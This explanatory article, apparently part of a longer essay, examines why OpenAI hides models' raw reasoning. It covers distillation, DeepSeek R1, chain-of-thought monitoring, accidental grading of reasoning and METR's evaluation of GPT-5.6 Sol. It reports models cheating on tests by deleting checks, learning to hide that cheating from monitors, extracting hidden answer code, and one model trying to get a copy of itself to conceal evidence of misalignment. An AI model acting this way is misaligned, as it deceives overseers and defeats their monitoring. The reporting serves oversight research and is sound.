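OpenAI makes an exception for gpt-oss, whose weights it has released. Developers discussing the API in *Purpose of response.reasoning_text* learned that the API's field for raw reasoning text was for this model. Hiding the text would achieve little, since people can run gpt-oss themselves and read its reasoning.

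For its other models, OpenAI has added protections around the hidden reasoning. A program often calls a model several times during one task, and the model works better if it can use its earlier reasoning. The API therefore gives the program a "reasoning item" to send back with the next request. When OpenAI isn't storing the conversation, this item contains the encrypted reasoning, which the developer can pass on but can't read.

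The API now discards encrypted reasoning items if the developer switches to a different family of models, moves to a less capable model, or changes organisation or user partway through a conversation. From GPT-6.2 onwards, it also discards them if someone has edited the earlier part of the conversation. OpenAI's guide calls the removals "one of our safeguards against distillation". The June 2026 version didn't include that passage. OpenAI doesn't explain what attack it has in mind. One possibility is that a competitor could pass a strong model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model, which might be easier to trick into repeating it in a visible answer.

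## Whether the reasons for hiding the reasoning held up

OpenAI was still adding protections against distillation in 2026, long after its competitors had their own reasoning models. DeepSeek announced its trial version of R1 ten weeks after o1-preview came out, when OpenAI had published only a handful of raw chains of thought. DeepSeek therefore either did not need OpenAI's hidden text or found a substitute for it.

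### How DeepSeek says it trained R1

DeepSeek says it did not need o1's hidden reasoning. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe training V3-Base, an ordinary language model, by reinforcement learning without any examples of reasoning to imitate. The training rewarded the resulting model, R1-Zero, for reaching the right answer and for marking off its reasoning from its answer, regardless of the content of the reasoning.

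For each question, the model made 16 attempts, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a longer version of the same paper. The training program then scored each attempt against the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 fail, they get the same score and the model learns nothing from the question, so the method needs a base model that sometimes succeeds. V3-Base started at 15.6% on the 2024 AIME. After training, R1-Zero solved 77.9%, slightly more than the 74% OpenAI had reported for o1. It had also started writing "wait" and rechecking its work, as o1 did in OpenAI's samples.

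R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. To make R1, DeepSeek collected R1-Zero's correct solutions and had people and a language model rewrite them in a conversational style. It trained V3-Base on thousands of these, then applied more reinforcement learning. Later it added about 600,000 reasoning examples from an intermediate version of R1. The finished model solved 79.8% of the AIME problems, so on this test the extra stages improved little on reinforcement learning alone.

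*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), a paper by other researchers, reports that the same kind of training significantly improved accuracy across diverse base models. This makes DeepSeek's account plausible, although it can't show what data DeepSeek used.

### What OpenAI has alleged

In January 2025, media reports suggested that researchers at OpenAI thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the referees of its *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

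DeepSeek did concede a more indirect link: some web pages in V3-Base's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though it said it had not included them on purpose. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* points out that this may have helped make V3-Base good at guessing, which the later training depended on. But these were ordinary answers that people had posted online, so hiding o1's chain of thought would not have kept them off the web.

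Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called DeepSeek's denial "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, who refereed the paper, said he couldn't be completely sure, but that other labs' attempts to replicate R1 suggested DeepSeek's training method was good enough without OpenAI's examples. DeepSeek has not published its training data, so outsiders cannot confirm or refute the denial.

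In a memo to the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs and said it had detected new methods of evading its defences (Taipei Times, 2026). According to extracts in The News, a Pakistani newspaper, OpenAI said it had seen people using accounts associated with DeepSeek employees to develop ways around its access restrictions, including third-party routers that masked where requests came from. OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of American models for distillation. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

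If OpenAI is right, DeepSeek was collecting outputs on purpose, but that wouldn't show that the outputs went into R1. The memo was also partly about DeepSeek's efforts to train R1's successor. Yusuf Mahmood didn't make this distinction in written testimony for a hearing of the same committee, where he stated that DeepSeek had created R1 through a "distillation attack". He added that DeepSeek had itself described using external data to improve the model, but that data need not have come from OpenAI.

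DeepSeek could have trained R1 in the way it describes and also collected OpenAI's outputs, for R1 or for something else. Either would weaken the case for hiding the raw reasoning, because the first would mean DeepSeek caught up without it, and the second would suggest DeepSeek thought the visible outputs were worth taking anyway.

### How much a competitor can learn from answers and summaries

In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) measured how useful a model's visible outputs are for training other models. They trained small "student" models on different kinds of material from two stronger "teacher" models. One teacher was R1, whose real chain of thought they could use for comparison. The other was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, which exposes only answers and summaries.

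They also had a helper model write detailed reasoning to fit the teacher's answers and summaries, then trained the student on this substitute for the hidden text. The table gives the scores of one student, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, on JEEBench, a set of hard physics, chemistry and mathematics problems.

| What the student trained on | Teacher: R1 | Teacher: GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 28.3% | 28.3% |
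| Answers | 21.6% | 27.6% |
| Answers and summaries | 24.0% | 1.6% |
| Synthetic reasoning, weak helper | 36.3% | 31.6% |
| Synthetic reasoning, helper trained on R1's reasoning | 37.1% | 43.7% |
| The teacher's raw chain of thought | 43.7% | hidden |

Training directly on answers and summaries made the student model worse. Its performance dropped so much with GPT-5.4 mini's summaries that it may have stopped working problems out before answering. OpenAI was therefore right that a competitor can't just train on the outputs it can see.

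The synthetic reasoning did much better. With a weak helper and R1 as the teacher, it improved the student's score about half as much as the raw text did. When Zhang and colleagues withheld the summaries as well, the score fell from 36.3% to 29.7%, barely above the student's starting score. Summaries can therefore give away a good part of what hiding the raw text protects, which is a drawback of showing users more.

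But the result for GPT-5.4 mini in the fifth row is less alarming than it looks. A student trained on R1's own reasoning also scored 43.7%, so the competitor gained nothing on this test by using OpenAI's model. R1 and GPT-5.4 mini are about equally good at these problems. The synthetic reasoning was most useful when the helper was much weaker than the teacher. In that case, a student trained on the synthetic reasoning scored 31.6%, compared with 19.7% for one trained on the helper's own reasoning. Collecting 10,000 responses from GPT-5.4 mini cost $173.

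These student models were small, and the best scored about half as high as R1 itself, which scores 87.1%. The gains also didn't extend to programming, where the student scored 28.9% both before training and after the best GPT-5.4 mini run. An improved student also doesn't prove that anyone has recovered the hidden reasoning text. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) makes this point about its own attempt to reconstruct reasoning from final answers. It checks that attempt against MiMo, a model whose real reasoning is available.

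The competitive reason for hiding o1's reasoning was probably sound in September 2024, when competitors had no other model like o1 to learn from. It was much weaker after January 2025, because DeepSeek allowed anyone to train on R1's reasoning. It becomes somewhat stronger whenever OpenAI's best model is well ahead of the best open one. Hiding the reasoning never prevented a capable competitor from developing a similar model through reinforcement learning.

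### What happens when developers punish bad thoughts

OpenAI's safety reason for hiding the reasoning relied on the claim that training a chain of thought to look acceptable would make it useless for monitoring. OpenAI first published some evidence for this in March 2025, a month after the fuller summaries appeared. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes experiments on a model in the same class as o1 and o3-mini during its training. The model had to complete unfinished programs so that they passed all their tests. It often cheated, for example by writing a function that skipped every test, and its chain of thought openly described the cheating, sometimes with the phrase "Let's hack".

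OpenAI had GPT-4o read the transcripts and flag the cheating. GPT-4o caught far more when it could read the model's chain of thought as well as its actions than when it saw the actions alone. OpenAI then tried lowering the model's reward whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning. The model cheated less and completed more tasks honestly, but the monitor missed almost all of the remaining cheating. In one case the model reasoned about how a counter in the program should work, without mentioning cheating, and then deleted the check that the test was supposed to make. The monitor in this experiment saw only the reasoning, and one that also read the code might have noticed the deletion.

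OpenAI advised developers not to put strong training pressure on the chain of thought, and to be extremely careful even with light pressure. It acknowledged that unrestricted reasoning might then be unfit to show to users, and suggested using a separate model to summarise or clean it up. OpenAI had already been doing this in ChatGPT, and the study gives a good reason for it.

The study doesn't refute the critics' objection that a company can show the reasoning without training on it. OpenAI tested the effect of punishing the reasoning, not the effect of showing it to anyone. In a later article on monitoring, OpenAI wrote that training teaches a reasoning model that its chain of thought is "a private space" where it can think without punishment. Reasoning can be private in that sense even if users read it.

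DeepSeek shows users all of R1's reasoning, and its paper supports OpenAI's argument that a company that did this would be tempted to shape the reasoning in training. The support is stronger than what OpenAI's own study provides. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the rewritten first-person examples were "primarily product-driven", because users find that style more engaging. DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language, although this slightly reduced its performance. When it trained R1 to be harmless, it graded the reasoning along with the answer. All three practices put pressure on the chain of thought, the first two largely for the reader's benefit. DeepSeek had never promised to avoid such pressure, so its example shows that the temptation is real but not that a company that had made the promise would break it.

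### The accidental grading of OpenAI's models

OpenAI made that promise, and in 2026 it disclosed that it had partly broken the promise by accident. During the reinforcement learning of several released models, some of the language models that graded their work could read their chains of thought. OpenAI found this when it built a system to detect such mistakes and ran it on past training.

OpenAI had shown Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, a draft of its disclosure that it had accidentally graded chains of thought during reinforcement learning. Redwood's assessment is in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic had made a similar mistake on a larger scale, exposing the reasoning in 8% of the training episodes for three of its models.

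OpenAI concluded that the damage was probably slight because letting the graders see the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the scores they gave, and the models' general score for monitorability (how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the reasoning) stayed about the same over the affected stages. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found the same monitorability score, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

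Redwood Research's reviewer mostly agreed, and said this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news had caused. The remaining concern is about rare events. Suppose a model mentioned a wish for power in one affected attempt in a thousand, and the grader marked down only those attempts. The model might learn to stop mentioning it without any change in a general score based on other kinds of behaviour. The reviewer put the chance of something like this at around 3%. It is hard to rule out because frontier training runs are so large that a tiny fraction of one may exceed most entire academic experiments, and OpenAI keeps the size of its runs secret.

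OpenAI came close to keeping its 2024 promise, judged by its intentions and by the 1.5%. But hiding the text from users did not prevent this breach, which came from a mistake inside the company. Outsiders could learn of it only because OpenAI chose to tell them. The reviewer wrote that OpenAI's case would not convince anyone who assumed the company was selecting its evidence.

The reviewer also thought other influences might matter more than the accident. OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of older ones, which could pass on bad habits of reasoning. Training that grades only the answer can also change the reasoning, because a model that learns to sound agreeable in its answers may start to do so in its reasoning. Hiding the chain of thought doesn't protect against either influence.

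### Whether models can disguise their reasoning

A model could also defeat monitoring by controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, published earlier in 2026, tests whether current models have that control. The researchers gave 13 models more than 13,000 tasks from existing benchmarks, each with an added instruction about the reasoning, such as to write only in lower case or avoid a certain word. They then counted how often the models followed the instruction in their chains of thought.

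Current frontier models seldom followed instructions about how to write their reasoning, with scores from 0.1% to 15.4%. In one example, GPT-5.2 Thinking had to reason about logic without using the word "XOR". Its reasoning used the word, acknowledged the mistake, and then repeated the word several times while going over what to do. Models are much better at controlling their answers, scoring 37.8% to 69.3% on similar instructions, according to The Decoder. The highest score it reports for reasoning is 36.1%, from Anthropic's older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

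Larger models had somewhat more control, but longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning reduced it. In one open model, control fell by more than a factor of ten during training. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores slightly.

OpenAI acknowledged that avoiding a word on request is a poor test of whether a model can hide a plan. A model with something to hide might leave it out, which could be easier than reasoning about XOR without naming it. The March 2025 experiment had already shown that a model can learn to omit its intentions if training rewards that. The low scores are still encouraging, because they suggest that a model can't easily disguise its reasoning just because it knows someone is reading. They also slightly weaken the case for hiding the reasoning from users.

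OpenAI promised to report these scores for new models, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking, and repeated its commitment not to train directly on the chain of thought. GPT-5.4 Thinking turned out to be one of the models whose chain of thought it had accidentally graded. The system card for the later GPT-5.6 has sections on monitorability and control, so OpenAI has kept up the reporting.

### Who can read the raw text now

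Anyone has been able to read gpt-oss's reasoning since August 2025. OpenAI has also let selected evaluators read the raw reasoning of its strongest models. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI had let it read GPT-5.6 Sol's raw chain of thought through the API. In 2024, by contrast, Apollo Research had to ask o1 to summarise its own reasoning.

METR needed to know how GPT-5.6 Sol was succeeding when it tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours, with an enormous margin of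 error, if it excluded those attempts. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. Actions alone can reveal some cheating, but the raw reasoning text also helps an evaluator judge whether the model knew it was breaking the rules.

METR found it reassuring that the cheating was so easy to see, and partly credited OpenAI's policy of not training against the chain of thought. If a future model appeared much better behaved, METR would worry that it had learned to evade detection. OpenAI had told METR about incidents inside the company in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR wrote that checking whether models are just getting better at evading monitors would require deep access to a company's internal systems, which pre-release evaluations don't provide.

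METR had this access under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR said it had not changed any conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. It warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

This compromise meets much of the safety researchers' objection, since someone outside OpenAI can now check what the models write, but it does little for everyone else. For example, a company that uses GPT-5.6 Sol to maintain its software might want to monitor the model's reasoning to catch it disabling a test, but it can give its monitor only the model's actions and whatever summaries the API returns. OpenAI found in 2025 that a monitor with only the actions missed much of the cheating, and it has not shown how much of that cheating a monitor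 would catch if it also had summaries.
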